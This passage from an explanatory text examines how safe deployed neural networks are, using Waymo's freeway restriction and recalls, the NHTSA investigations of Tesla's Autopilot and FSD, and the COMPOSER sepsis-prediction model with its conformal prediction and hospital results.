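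California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) restricted Waymo's permit on 11 November. KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’* quotes the DMV's spokesman, who called the driverless freeway operations "an imminent hazard to public safety" because the cars had repeatedly entered zones where people were working. The order covers driverless testing as well as passenger service. *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* (Aguilar Prieto, 2026) reports that Waymo then stopped carrying passengers on freeways everywhere, which affected five of its operating areas. Its taxis still serve city streets. The November recalls cover all 4,488 of Waymo's vehicles, and on 30 November the company was still working on a remedy for the problem with closed lanes.

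The 82% figure covers only surface streets, because Waymo has too few freeway miles for a statistical result, so it is not evidence in the dispute over freeways. Crash statistics would also not include a car that drives past construction workers without touching anyone, even if only luck prevented an injury. The DMV acted on near misses, which is sensible for rare situations because waiting for enough injuries to prove a hazard would let people get hurt.

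Construction closures are also hard to specify. Crews set out cones, signs and vehicles differently each time, and the closure overrides the map and the lane markings. Engineers can't list every arrangement, just as they couldn't list every object that resembles an aircraft.

### Evidence after a software update

Each recall changes the system on which Waymo is building a record. Under Ladkin and Littlewood's conditions for statistical testing, the count of failure-free operation should restart after every change. If the taxis drove 5 million miles a week, a new version would need more than a year without a death to reach 275 million miles, and Waymo would almost certainly replace it before then.

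Waymo combines the miles driven by all versions of its driving system. It argues that splitting them would leave too few for firm conclusions, and that researchers routinely combine data on different manufacturers' emergency braking systems in the same way. This is reasonable for measuring the service's record so far, but it gives less evidence about how the next version will behave. Although most updates probably leave most behaviour unchanged, nobody can tell from the weights which behaviours retraining has changed.

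The record is also evidence about Waymo's process for approving new versions. If that process has produced many safe versions, that is some reason to trust the next one. But by Littlewood and Strigini's formula, even an unbroken run of successes justifies only limited trust, and the corrections Waymo approved through this process for handling school buses and closed lanes did not fully work.

For common types of crash, an operator can discover fairly quickly that a new version is worse. At the present rate, the taxis should have 6.7 injury crashes in 10 million miles, a distance they cover in weeks. Suppose the operator investigates whenever it counts 12 or more over that distance. If the crash rate hasn't changed, this will happen about 4% of the time. If the new version has doubled the rate, the operator has a 69% chance of noticing, but by then the worse version will have caused six or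 seven additional injury crashes. The check also can't detect worse performance in a situation that arises only a few times in 10 million miles.

Before releasing a new version, engineers therefore need to look for regressions, which are things the old version did correctly and the new one does not. They usually run both versions on the same library of recorded or simulated scenes. Comparing total scores is not enough, because a version that fails less often overall can still fail in new places. If the old version fails 20 of 1,000 scenes and the new one fails 15, the new one may have corrected 12 failures and introduced 7, and one of the 7 might involve a school bus. Engineers should examine every new failure and block the release if any of them concerns a critical situation.

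Waymo and Uber have both replayed real crashes in simulation. Waymo reconstructed fatal crashes between human drivers in Chandler, Arizona, and replaced one of the drivers with its software. The software avoided all of the crashes when it replaced the driver who had started them, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. After the death in Tempe, Uber replayed the scene with newer software, which recognised the pedestrian 4.5 seconds before the original impact and began braking more than 4 seconds before it. Such a test can confirm that engineers have corrected a known failure, but it is weaker evidence of how the software would handle similar scenes, particularly if the engineers used the recording to develop the correction.

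A replay also becomes less informative once the new version drives differently from the old one, because the recording no longer shows what the sensors would have seen or how other people would have reacted. A simulator has to fill in the missing data, and its errors may make the software look better than it is. Staged closures on a test track avoid this problem but are expensive and offer less variety. Waymo is also continuing to test on freeways with trained specialists on board, according to EconoTimes' *Waymo Pauses Commercial Freeway Rides After California DMV Restriction* (2026).

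The DMV will lift its restriction when Waymo shows that it has fixed the problem. As with obstacles on a railway, about 300 independent closures without a mistake would show a failure rate below 1%, if the closures are typical of those on real freeways and the network was not trained on them. If the company then retrains the network, it should repeat the test, preferably with closures that the new version has never encountered.

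## Driver assistance: relying on a person to catch the network's errors

Waymo removes the driver and limits where its cars may go, while other companies require a driver to watch the road and correct the software's mistakes. Tesla's Autopilot and Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, are the best-known driver-supervised systems. Autopilot keeps the car in its lane and at a safe distance from the car in front. FSD also changes lanes, turns at junctions and responds to traffic lights.

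The word "supervised" in the product name means that a driver watches the car. It does not refer to supervised learning, in which engineers train a network on labelled examples.

Both systems are at Level 2 on the industry's scale of driving automation. The software steers, accelerates and brakes, but the driver remains responsible for everything the car does. A company can therefore sell a network that nobody has shown to be dependable on its own, as long as drivers catch its errors. NHTSA has been investigating since 2021 whether they do.

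### Cameras and recorded human driving

Tesla began to drop radar in mid-2021, and FSD now relies on cameras alone to see the road, according to NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026). Before version 12, which reached customers in early 2024, FSD combined perception networks with extensive hand-written driving code. Tesla stated in that version's release notes that a single network trained on millions of video clips had replaced more than 300,000 lines of this code for city streets.

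People still label some of the data. A letter from two US senators to NHTSA (Office of Senator Markey, 2026) describes workers who label road markings and other details in videos from Tesla's cars. Tesla discloses too little for outsiders to tell how much of the current version's training imitates human drivers.

### How small errors accumulate

Imitation learning is supervised learning in which the input is what a driver saw and the label is what the driver did. Engineers can test the trained network on recordings held back from training by counting how often it would have acted differently from the driver. But the driver's actions determined where the car was in those recordings, so the test doesn't capture how the network's own steering would change the camera images it receives next.

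A car travelling at 110 km/h and pointing one degree away from the direction of its lane drifts sideways by about half a metre per second and reaches the lane marking in less than two seconds. Waymo's researchers found with ChauffeurNet that recordings of good driving contain few examples of recovering from errors. The network is therefore more likely to make another error once the car has drifted, which takes the car further from the situations in its training data.

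Ross and Bagnell (2010) calculated how bad this can get in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*. Let ε be the probability of an error at each step while the situation is still familiar, and T the number of steps. If the car returned to a familiar situation after every error, the expected number of errors would be Tε. In the worst case it never recovers, and every step after the first error is wrong too. The expected number is then at most

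ε · (T + (T − 1) + … + 1) = ε · T(T + 1)/2

A network that makes ten decisions per second takes 600 steps in a minute. If ε is one in 10,000, the first formula gives 0.06 errors per minute and the second about 18, or 300 times as many. Real cars do far better than this worst case, but the calculation explains why a network with an excellent score on recordings may still drive badly.

The usual remedy is to add artificial examples, as Waymo's researchers did. Another, which Ross, Gordon and Bagnell proposed in 2011, is to let the network drive, record the situations it gets into and have a person label the correct action for each. Supervised cars can supply similar data, because whenever a driver takes over, the recording shows where the network had taken the car and how the driver corrected it. The recording contains no correction for errors the driver missed.

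### Autopilot and inattentive drivers

NHTSA has conducted three large investigations into these systems. The numbers of vehicles overlap, since many cars have both Autopilot and FSD.

| Subject | Opened | Vehicles | Incidents | Latest known stage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autopilot and driver attention | August 2021 | 2,031,220 | 467 relevant crashes | Closed in April 2024 after a recall; NHTSA then began to examine the remedy |
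| FSD in reduced visibility | October 2024 | 3,203,754 | 9 crashes, one of them fatal | Engineering analysis; Tesla's last answers due in September 2026 |
| FSD and traffic violations | October 2025 | 2,882,566 | 58 at the start, including 14 crashes | Preliminary evaluation; NHTSA and Tesla in talks in spring 2026 |

The first investigation began after Teslas using Autopilot hit emergency vehicles at the scenes of earlier accidents. The Drive's *Tesla Nearing Recall for Autopilot as Feds Escalate Investigation* reports that these scenes were visible for an average of eight seconds before impact. In 11 crashes the driver took no evasive action in the last two to five seconds, even though the car had detected hands on the wheel. A driver can keep a hand on the wheel while looking elsewhere, so detecting hands is poor evidence of attention.

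NHTSA had analysed 956 crashes by the time it closed the case. Its *Autopilot System Driver Controls* (2024) excludes 489 of them, for reasons such as insufficient data or another driver being at fault. In 211 of the remaining 467, the Tesla hit something ahead that an attentive driver would have had time to respond to. These 211 crashes killed 14 people. In another 145, the car left a slippery road, and in the other 111 it left the road after the driver had accidentally switched off the steering function.

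Those accidental disengagements show how a driver's correction can cause a crash. Turning the wheel firmly enough cancelled the automatic steering but left the cruise control on, so the car kept its speed while nobody steered. In 43 of the 55 cases that NHTSA examined in detail, the crash came less than five seconds later. Competing systems that the agency tested let the driver steer and then resumed lane keeping automatically.

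For 109 of the collisions with something ahead, investigators could measure how long the hazard had been visible. According to NHTSA's *Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (2024), it was visible for at least five seconds in 59 cases and for less than two seconds in only eight. Among 135 incidents with data on the driver's response, 82% of drivers braked in the last second or not at all. This is strong evidence that many of these drivers were not watching the road, but it does not show how often other drivers caught an error in time, because there is no crash to investigate when they do.

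Tesla recalled the affected cars in December 2023 and sent them a software update. According to Teslarati, the update made visual alerts more prominent, added checks on the driver, and introduced suspension of the steering function for people who repeatedly fail to pay attention. NHTSA soon doubted that this was enough. Its *Recall 23V838 Remedy Effectiveness* (2024) cites 20 crashes after the update and notes that owners had to opt in to part of the remedy and could easily reverse it. PropertyCasualty360's *NHTSA questions if Tesla recall fixed Autopilot faults* (2024) reports that the agency's tests with the cabin camera covered found no difference in when warnings began before and after the update.

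NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 23V838* (2026) records that Tesla had updated 98.8% of the cars by January 2026. This figure does not measure whether the update keeps drivers attentive, and it is unclear whether NHTSA has since reached a conclusion on that question.

### Glare, fog and dust

FSD has a runtime monitor that should detect when camera visibility is too poor and warn the driver. Its purpose is much the same as that of the out-of-distribution check in SMIRK, the simulated pedestrian braking system. In the crashes that NHTSA reviewed, the monitor did not detect the poor visibility or gave no warning until immediately before the impact. In the crashes discovered during the investigation, FSD had also lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it.

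The fatal crash happened on 28 November 2023. Tesla reported it to NHTSA the following June and began work on an improved monitor the next day. Tesla concluded that the improvement might have made a difference in three of the nine crashes. It also told the agency that gaps in its data and labelling had prevented it from identifying such crashes consistently, so there may have been more than nine.

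In March 2026 NHTSA upgraded the case to an engineering analysis. KSL's *US agency upgrades probe into 3.2 million Tesla vehicles over self-driving crashes* describes this as a required step before the agency can seek a recall. NHTSA (2026), which opened the analysis, focuses on whether the monitor warns drivers early enough for them to respond.

NHTSA's questions show that it is concerned about the monitor's threshold. In *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), the agency asks how many training examples showed fog, glare or dust, and how many correct and false detections the monitor makes. It also asks what Tesla did to reduce unnecessary braking in poor visibility, whether this made the system miss more real hazards, and why a 2024 update changed one warning from red to yellow and removed its chime. Drivers may start to ignore a monitor that warns too often, but one that warns less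 readily leaves them less time to take over when the cameras are blinded.

The same letter requests everything related to an internal Tesla document called "Radar Saves Us". The title suggests somebody at the company saw a safety benefit in radar, which Tesla was removing, but the contents are not public. Tesla had until 23 September 2026 to complete its answers, according to NHTSA's *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for EA26002-01* (2026).

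### Red lights and wrong lanes

The third investigation concerns errors that the driver could plainly see. NHTSA's *Traffic safety violations while Full Self Driving ("FSD") is engaged* (2025) describes 58 incidents, in which cars drove through red lights or moved into lanes for oncoming traffic and 23 people were injured. In six crashes, FSD had entered a junction on red, in at least some cases after stopping correctly and then setting off again.

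Several incidents happened at the same junction in Joppa, Maryland, which suggests that the scene there consistently triggers the same error. Tesla has since acted to correct the problem there. It is harder to know how many other junctions trigger the same error.

These errors also leave the driver little time to react. The driver may have no sign that anything is wrong until the car moves, and a car that accelerates from a stop line at 2 metres per second squared is four metres past the line after two seconds. NHTSA is therefore examining whether drivers have enough warning to supervise such manoeuvres. If they don't, monitoring their attention more closely will not help much.

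NHTSA followed up with an information request in December 2025 (*Information Request ID PE25012-01*, 2025), and EVMagz reports that the count of alleged violations had passed 80 by then. Tesla asked for more time, saying in January that 8,313 records still needed manual review, according to an NHTSA memo (2026). The agency extended some of the deadlines again in February (*Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for PE25012-01*, 2026). In April, Insurance Journal's *NHTSA Ends Probe Into Tesla Remote Driving Feature After Software Updates* (2026) described a series of meetings between NHTSA and Tesla. It is unclear whether NHTSA has since upgraded or closed the case.

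### How quickly people can take over

At 110 km/h a car travels about 61 metres during two seconds of inattention. Suppose a stationary vehicle comes into view 120 metres ahead and the network does not react. An attentive driver who needs 1.5 seconds to respond and then brakes at 8 metres per second squared stops after 104 metres. A driver who looks up two seconds after the vehicle comes into view, and needs the same time to respond, has only 13 metres left for braking and hits it at about 97 km/h.

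In experiments, people often need longer than 1.5 seconds. For *Takeover Time in Highly Automated Vehicles* (2017), Eriksson and Stanton put 26 people in a simulated car that drove itself at 70 mph and occasionally prompted them to take over. There was no danger, so they could take over when they were ready. The median time was about 4.6 seconds when they had been watching the road and 6.1 seconds when they had been reading, and the slowest took almost 26 seconds. People react faster in an emergency. Zhang, de Winter and colleagues (2019) combined 129 studies in *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* and found an average of about 2.7 seconds, during which a car at 110 km/h travels 83 metres.

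Most of these studies measured the time from a request to take over. A Tesla driver often gets no request, because an obstacle that the network has overlooked does not trigger one, so the driver first has to realise that the car is not going to react.

In *Automation Expectation Mismatch* (Victor, Tivesten and colleagues, 2018), participants on a test track supervised a car that drove reliably for half an hour. Then the car in front changed lanes and revealed a stationary car or a large rubbish bag, and the automation did not respond. Reminders had kept the participants' eyes on the road and their hands on the wheel, and some had received explicit instructions about the system's limits. Even so, 21 of 76 drivers (28%) hit the object while looking at it. They evidently expected the car to respond to it, and a camera that checks where a driver is looking cannot detect that expectation.

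### Why a better system can have a worse supervisor

Drivers become less attentive as they get used to driver assistance. Reagan and colleagues (2021), in *Disengagement from driving when using automation during a 4-week field trial*, gave 20 volunteers cars with different kinds of driver assistance, with only ten people per model. After a month with a Volvo that kept itself in its lane, drivers were more than twice as likely to show signs of disengagement as at the start. They were also about 12 times as likely to have both hands off the wheel as when driving manually.

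People also miss more of what they are looking for when it is rare, even if they are trying hard. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), in *Rare items often missed in visual searches*, asked people to find tools in cluttered images that resembled X-rays of luggage. When half the images contained a tool, they missed 7% of the tools. When only one image in 100 did, they missed 30%. A driver watching for a network's next error has a similar task, with far longer gaps between errors.

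Driver complacency can cancel out an improvement in the network. Suppose the network makes a dangerous error every 100 km and the driver misses 1% of these errors, which leaves one uncorrected error per 10,000 km. If engineers make the errors ten times rarer but the driver becomes complacent and misses 10% of them, the result is still one per 10,000 km. A driver who covers 20,000 km a year also gets less practice, correcting 18 errors a year instead of 198.

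Drivers cannot easily judge how much to trust the car. After 5,000 km without a dangerous error, a driver can conclude from the 3/n rule, with 95% confidence, only that such errors occur less than about once in 1,700 km. A rate near that limit would be far too high for a car without a driver, yet those 5,000 km probably convince the driver that the car is safe.

Tesla's publicity may encourage this trust. In its July letter, NHTSA listed 15 public statements and asked Tesla whether each was accurate. One is a post by Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk. A driver had asked about texting while using FSD, and Musk replied, "Depending on context of surrounding traffic, yes". In another, Tesla claimed that FSD could drive in whiteout conditions.

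### What Tesla's crash rates measure

Tesla points out that it tells drivers to supervise, and argues that its cars crash less often when they use FSD. According to the senators' letter, the company's finance chief has called such a car "10x safer" than one driven by a person, and Musk has shown a chart claiming 85% fewer crashes. The letter draws on a Reuters investigation of May 2026 to criticise the comparison:

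- **Definition of a crash.** Tesla counted its own crashes in which an airbag inflated, but compared them with national figures for crashes after which a vehicle was towed away. The second category includes many milder crashes.
- **Age of the cars.** The average American car is much older than the average Tesla and has fewer safety features.
- **Time window.** Tesla attributes a crash to FSD only if the system was on within the last five seconds. NHTSA's reporting rule uses 30 seconds, which also covers a driver who took over ten seconds before the impact.
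- **Missing reports.** A car whose antenna breaks in a severe crash may send no data.

Electrek's *Tesla's own AI trainers don't trust 'Full Self-Driving' or its safety stats* puts the resulting inflation of the human crash rate behind Musk's chart at a factor of three. Correcting for that would shrink the 85% reduction to 55%, which would still be a considerable benefit if the rest of the comparison were fair.

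A car with driver assistance may not be safer even if it has fewer crashes per mile, because drivers choose where to use the system. Suppose people have one crash per million miles on motorways and three on other roads. If 90% of assisted miles are on motorways but only 40% of unassisted miles are, an assisted car that is exactly as safe as a human driver on each type of road will have 1.2 crashes per million miles, compared with 2.2 for unassisted driving. Its crash rate will be 45% lower even though the system prevents no crashes. Differences in who uses the system can distort the comparison in the same way, as can drivers switching it off when traffic gets difficult.

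Even a perfect comparison would measure the network and its driver together. Waymo's record comes from cars with no driver in them, but Tesla's rates also depend on drivers correcting the network's errors. A buyer could learn from such a comparison whether using FSD is safer than driving unaided, but not how the network would perform alone. To judge that, outsiders would need to know how often drivers intervene and what would have happened if they had not.

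In the Reuters investigation reprinted by Carrier Management (2026), seven former Tesla data labellers said they would not trust FSD to drive them. They saw many of its mistakes in their work but perhaps few of its uneventful journeys, so their opinion is better evidence of the kinds of mistakes FSD makes than of how often it makes them.

The official crash reports are of little use because Tesla withholds much of their content as confidential business information. In each of two fatal crashes in October 2025, another vehicle hit a Tesla that had stopped in a live motorway lane with driver assistance on. Tesla redacted the description of events and the software version in both reports, according to *Tesla's driver assist faces new pressure after two fatal crashes* (Popa, 2026). The Dutch vehicle authority approved FSD for use in April 2026 and, at Tesla's request, kept its safety review secret.

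In August 2026 a Tesla crossed the median of a New Jersey highway and killed the driver of an oncoming car. Police said the Tesla's driver had lost control. *Tesla confirms Autopilot/FSD was 'engaged' when car crossed a median* (Lambert, 2026) found that Tesla's own report lists driver assistance as "Verified Engaged". *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes* (Hill and Parkinson, 2026) covered further cases in November. "Engaged" means only that the system was on at some point in the 30 seconds before the crash. The public cannot tell from these reports whether the network made an error, whether the driver had time to correct it, or whether the driver's own action caused the crash.

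## Recognising sepsis in hospital patients: changing data and a network that can abstain

Hospitals also use networks whose errors staff are supposed to catch, but a nurse usually has minutes or hours to do so, compared with seconds for a driver. One common use is early warning of sepsis, a condition in which the body's response to an infection damages its own organs. Sepsis accounts for about one in three hospital deaths in the United States. Antibiotics and fluids help most when they start early, and *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (2026) cites a 4% increase in mortality for each hour of delay. But early sepsis is hard to recognise because heart failure, a blood clot in the lung and many other conditions can look similar.

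COMPOSER, a neural network from the University of California San Diego, reads patients' records once an hour and estimates their risk of developing sepsis in the next few hours. If a patient is too unlike those in its training data, it gives no estimate. COMPOSER is tiny compared with a vision network, and each of its inputs has a defined meaning. Its main problems are uncertain labels and data that change from one hospital to the next.

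### Labels that depend on doctors' decisions

No single test shows whether a patient has sepsis, so researchers have to infer the labels from records. Shashikumar, Wardi and colleagues (2021), who introduced COMPOSER in *Artificial intelligence sepsis prediction algorithm learns to say "I don't know"*, followed the international definition called Sepsis-3. They labelled a patient as septic if the record met two conditions:

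1. Clinicians suspected an infection. They took a blood culture and gave intravenous antibiotics for at least three days, ordering the antibiotics within 72 hours of the culture or the culture within 24 hours of the antibiotics.
2. The patient's organs got worse around that time. The SOFA score, which grades organ failure, rose by at least two points between 48 hours before the suspicion and 24 hours after it.

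The moment of suspicion counts as the onset of sepsis, so COMPOSER partly learns to predict what clinicians will do. A patient whose sepsis nobody recognised counts as non-septic, while a patient whose organs failed for another reason may count as septic if doctors gave antibiotics as a precaution.

The definition is also disputed. According to *Machine learning for early detection of sepsis*, critics argue that Sepsis-3 detects the condition late, and the US Medicare agency still uses an older definition to measure hospitals' quality of care. The San Diego researchers required four days of antibiotics instead of three in their later studies.

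### How the timing of tests reveals the answer

Clinicians order more tests when they are worried. A lactate test at three in the morning, whatever its result, suggests that somebody already suspects sepsis. A network that learned to use this clue could score well on old records but would be of little use on the ward, because it would warn staff about patients they were already worried about. It might also fail at a hospital that tests everyone's lactate on arrival.

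COMPOSER uses 34 vital signs and laboratory values, their recent trends, and background facts such as age. If there is no new measurement, it keeps the old one but multiplies it by a weight that shrinks with time:

f(δ) = 2 · (1 − 1/(1 + e^(−α²δ/24)))

Here δ is the number of hours since the measurement, and training sets α for each variable. A fresh value has a weight of 1. With α = 1, the weight falls to 0.54 after a day and 0.24 after two. Because the values are scaled to have an average of zero, an old result gradually fades towards the average. The network can discount old results without directly using how often staff ordered a test. It still depends partly on those orders, because an abnormal lactate result appears only if somebody ordered the test.

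In intensive care, COMPOSER's first alarm came a median of 8.4 hours before clinicians suspected an infection. In the emergency department, where the hospital later introduced the system, the median was only one hour.

### Conformal prediction

COMPOSER condenses its inputs into 40 numbers. A method called conformal prediction compares these with the numbers for reference patients from the training data before a second small network uses them to calculate a risk score between 0 and 1. This comparison serves the same purpose as the out-of-distribution check in SMIRK, the simulated braking system.

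The comparison starts with the similarity between two patients, measured by the cosine of the angle between their lists of numbers. With only two numbers per patient, (3, 4) and (4, 3) have a similarity of

(3·4 + 4·3) / (5·5) = 0.96

while (3, 4) and (−4, 3) have a similarity of zero. A patient's strangeness is the sum of these similarities to all the others, with a minus sign. COMPOSER has one reference set of septic examples and one of non-septic examples. For each set, it calculates

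p = (number of reference examples at least as strange as the new patient) / (number of reference examples)

Suppose each set has 99 examples. For one new patient, three septic examples and twelve non-septic ones are at least as strange as the patient, which gives p-values of 3/99 ≈ 0.03 and 12/99 ≈ 0.12. COMPOSER calculates a risk score because at least one p-value is above 0.05. For another patient, whose record contains a typing error, the counts are two and zero. Both p-values are below 0.05, so COMPOSER marks the patient as indeterminate and gives no score.

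Suppose the new patient and the reference examples are exchangeable, which means that every order in which the hundred could have arrived is equally likely. The new patient's strangeness is then equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 100. With the threshold of 0.05, COMPOSER rejects the patient against one set only if the patient is among the five strangest, which happens with a probability of 5%. This holds however complicated the data are and however poor the network is. Shashikumar and colleagues make the slightly stronger assumption that the patient and the examples are independent draws from the same distribution.

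Distribution shift breaks this assumption. If a hospital's patients are older than the reference patients, or its staff order different tests, a new patient no longer has an equal chance of each rank, and the 5% figure does not hold. A rise in rejections is a useful warning of such a shift, but it is not guaranteed to occur. Even without a shift, conformal prediction in this form does not guarantee that accepted patients' scores are correct. A septic patient who closely resembles the non-septic examples passes the check and may get a low score.

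COMPOSER doesn't meet the assumption even in its own hospital. The researchers selected the reference examples by how complete their data were and how well the network had classified them, rather than at random. Successive hours of one patient's record also resemble each other. In the published tests, COMPOSER rejected 14% to 28% of non-septic hours and 7% to 14% of septic ones, all above 5%. The 0.05 is therefore a setting that the researchers tuned the system around, not a known error rate.

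A rejected patient triggers no alert, and staff continue with their usual care. Abstaining therefore does little harm if they remain watchful, but the nurse gets no warning after either a rejection or a low risk score. Shashikumar and colleagues acknowledge that it is not obvious how staff should treat the two differently. They suggest ordering further tests when missing data caused the rejection, and using the weekly rejection rate to decide when to adjust the network. Rejections seem to have ruled out an alert for few septic patients. In the median test group, COMPOSER rejected all the septic hours of 1.1% of septic patients.

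### From San Diego to Emory

Shashikumar and colleagues trained COMPOSER on patients from San Diego and tested it unchanged on other patients from San Diego and from Emory University Hospital in Atlanta. The six training and test groups contained 515,720 patients. The AUC in the table measures how well the scores separate septic from non-septic hours, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

| Patients | Number | Septic hours | Sensitivity | Specificity | Alerts that were right | AUC |
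|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| San Diego, intensive care | 3,406 | 4.1% | 80.1% | 93.0% | 38.0% | 0.953 |
| Emory, intensive care | 45,812 | 3.0% | 78.9% | 90.7% | 24.3% | 0.925 |
| San Diego, emergency | 19,807 | 4.7% | 78.1% | 93.5% | 20.1% | 0.945 |
| Emory, emergency | 330,299 | 2.7% | 70.5% | 94.7% | 13.4% | 0.938 |

Sensitivity is the proportion of septic hours that COMPOSER flags, and specificity is the proportion of non-septic hours that it does not flag. COMPOSER transferred well as measured by the AUC. The change was larger for a nurse, because the proportion of alerts that were correct fell by about a third in both departments. The lower frequency of sepsis at Emory is enough to explain the fall in the emergency department. It explains a little more than half of the fall in intensive care, and most of the rest comes from a higher rate of false alarms.

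The conformal check cannot detect every kind of shift. It tests one patient's inputs at a time, so it may flag unfamiliar values or gaps in the data. It does not detect that sepsis has become rarer if the individual patients still look familiar. It also cannot detect that doctors at another hospital take blood cultures later, which would change the labels of otherwise identical patients.

The published comparison also leaves it unclear how much the check helps. In intensive care at Emory, COMPOSER raised 85% fewer false alarms than a plain neural network with the same inputs. Yet Shashikumar and colleagues report that nearly the same proportion of alerts were correct for both, 24.3% and 23.0%. For both results to hold, the plain network would need about six times as many correct alerts as COMPOSER, which seems implausible.

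Distribution shift also affects simpler models. Epic, a maker of hospital record software, sold a sepsis model that many American hospitals adopted. According to *Systems Bioengineering of Septic Shock Metabolism*, an outside validation on 38,455 hospital stays found an AUC of 0.63 and a sensitivity of 33%, and only 12% of the alerts were correct. The tested model was a penalised regression, a weighted sum of risk factors, not a neural network. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (2026) reports that its AUC ranged from 0.47 to 0.83 across outside studies, so in at least one it did worse than chance. A March 2026 meta-analysis, *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support Tools*, found that Epic's models generally scored lower in outside studies than in the company's own.

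The second version of Epic's sepsis model is an ensemble of decision trees that each hospital trains on its own data, which should reduce the shift. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (2026) tested it on 227,091 hospital stays in four health systems. The AUC rose to between 0.82 and 0.92, but performance still varied considerably between institutions and most alerts were false.

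### Why only one alert in seven is right

Even a fairly accurate model raises many false alarms when the condition is rare. Suppose 2% of patients are septic, and a model has a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 90%. Among 1,000 patients, 20 are septic and the model flags 16 of them. It also flags 10% of the other 980, which makes 98 false alerts. The proportion of correct alerts is

16 / (16 + 98) ≈ 14%

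or about one in seven. Finding every septic patient would raise this only to 17%, since the false alerts would remain. Halving the false alerts, with a specificity of 95%, would raise it to 25%.

The same arithmetic makes the absence of an alert look more reassuring than it is. In this example, 99.5% of the patients without an alert are free of sepsis, but a model that never raised an alert would be right about 98% of all patients. COMPOSER's corresponding figure of 99.6% for Emory's emergency patients is less impressive because 97.3% of their hours were non-septic.

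Hourly predictions add to the burden of false alarms on staff. COMPOSER raised 0.042 false alarms per patient-hour in the test data from San Diego's emergency departments, which would be about 20 a day in a department with 20 patients. Not all of these would waste the staff's time, since roughly half of COMPOSER's false alarms were for patients with another serious problem, such as an infection without organ failure or a need for mechanical ventilation.

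### Setting the threshold

A hospital chooses the risk score above which staff get an alert. In principle, it should weigh the benefit B of a correct alert against the harm C of a false one. If p is the probability that the patient is septic, an alert is worthwhile when p·B exceeds (1 − p)·C, or

p > C / (B + C)

If a correct alert does nine times as much good as a false one does harm, the alert threshold is a 10% probability of sepsis. The formula needs real probabilities, which COMPOSER's scores are not, because its developers trained it on equal numbers of septic and non-septic hours. The San Diego team instead chose a threshold score that would give 80% sensitivity and accepted the resulting false alarms.

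Each false alert also does more harm when there are many, because staff start to dismiss correct alerts too. This alert fatigue resembles the complacency of drivers who supervise a car. Suppose staff act on only 60% of the alerts in the example above because there are so many. They then treat about 10 of the 20 septic patients early. A stricter threshold with a sensitivity of 65% and a specificity of 96% finds only 13 septic patients but cuts the number of alerts from 114 to 52. If staff act on 90% of these, they treat about 12 patients early, so the less sensitive setting would be better for patients.

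*Impact of a deep learning sepsis prediction model on quality of care and survival* (Boussina, Shashikumar and colleagues, 2024) describes how San Diego limited the burden of alerts. Physicians first reviewed COMPOSER's results in a silent trial, and the developers adjusted the model. In use, when a nurse opens a high-risk patient's chart, an alert lists the main reasons for the score. The nurse can reply that no infection is suspected, that treatment is already under way or that they will notify a doctor immediately. Each answer silences the alert for 8 or 12 hours, and no alert appears once staff have started the standard sepsis treatment.

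The two emergency departments, which see about 100,000 patients a year, had an average of 235 alerts a month, or 1.65 per nurse. Nurses promised to notify a doctor for more than half of the alerts and closed only 5.9% without an answer. These proportions stayed stable, but five months may be too short for fatigue to show.

### Deaths before and after COMPOSER

COMPOSER went live on 7 December 2022. Boussina and colleagues compared 5,065 septic patients from the preceding 705 days with 1,152 from the following 145 days. To estimate what would have happened without the alerts, they used a statistical model of the earlier trend, adjusted for season, patients' age and illness, and other factors.

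| Outcome | Before | Expected without alerts | Observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Died in hospital | 10.3% | 11.4% | 9.5% |
| Received the complete standard treatment | 48.3% | 48.4% | 53.4% |
| Received antibiotics in time | 82.8% | 82.8% | 84.6% |
| Received enough fluid in time | 54.2% | 53.9% | 59.3% |
| Moved to intensive care | 32.6% | 32.5% | 31.8% |

All differences between expected and observed values are statistically significant except the last. The death rate was 1.9 percentage points lower than expected (95% interval 0.3 to 3.5), which corresponds to 22 additional survivors. The decrease was significant at only one of the two hospitals.

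More than half of the estimated benefit comes from the model's prediction that the death rate would have risen to 11.4% without the alerts. A rise is plausible, since the alerts began in winter, when outcomes tend to be worse. But the simple difference between the two periods is 0.8 percentage points, which could easily be due to chance.

The roughly 1,120 alerts in the whole period also seem few for such a large effect. If one in five was right, as in earlier tests, they concerned about 225 septic patients, of whom about 26 would have died at the expected rate. Preventing 22 of these deaths would be an extraordinary result. The patients with alerts may have been sicker than average, or more of the alerts may have been right than in earlier tests. Boussina and colleagues also consider it possible that staff became more attentive to sepsis in general. The hospital had spent months preparing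 and training its nurses, and this training might have helped even without the network.

The sepsis label also depends on treatment. If the alerts led doctors to take cultures and give antibiotics to patients who were less ill, more mild cases would count as sepsis, and the death rate would fall even if the alerts saved no lives. The departments recorded 7.2 septic patients a day before the change and 7.9 after it, while deaths among them stayed at about 0.75 a day. Winter infections could explain the extra patients, and the median SOFA score at onset did not change, which is evidence against a large shift towards mild cases. The study cannot determine whether such a shift explains the lower death rate, because no comparable department went without the alerts at the same time. Boussina and colleagues also did not examine whether patients without sepsis received unnecessary antibiotics.

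The improvement in treatment is more convincing than the decrease in deaths, because the alerts were meant to change treatment. Brooks reported in 2024 that all the health system's emergency departments were using COMPOSER and that the hospital planned to extend it to inpatient wards.

### Evidence from trials

Randomised trials can separate the effect of an alert from seasons and other changes, but there are few of them. *Sepsis Alert Systems, Mortality, and Adherence in Emergency Departments* (2024) found 22 studies of such alerts, only one of them randomised. Taj, Osman and colleagues (2026) reviewed learned systems that gave live advice to clinicians in *Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Decision Support in Internal Medicine*. They rated the San Diego study as having a moderate risk of bias, and found two randomised studies on sepsis:

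- In a US emergency department with 598 septic patients, an alert combined with a message to a pharmacist cut the median time to antibiotics from 3.0 to 2.3 hours. Patients also spent more days alive and out of hospital.
- In a Thai hospital with 574 septic patients, 68% received antibiotics within an hour with a learned alert, compared with 60% with a conventional one. The median time fell by only four minutes.

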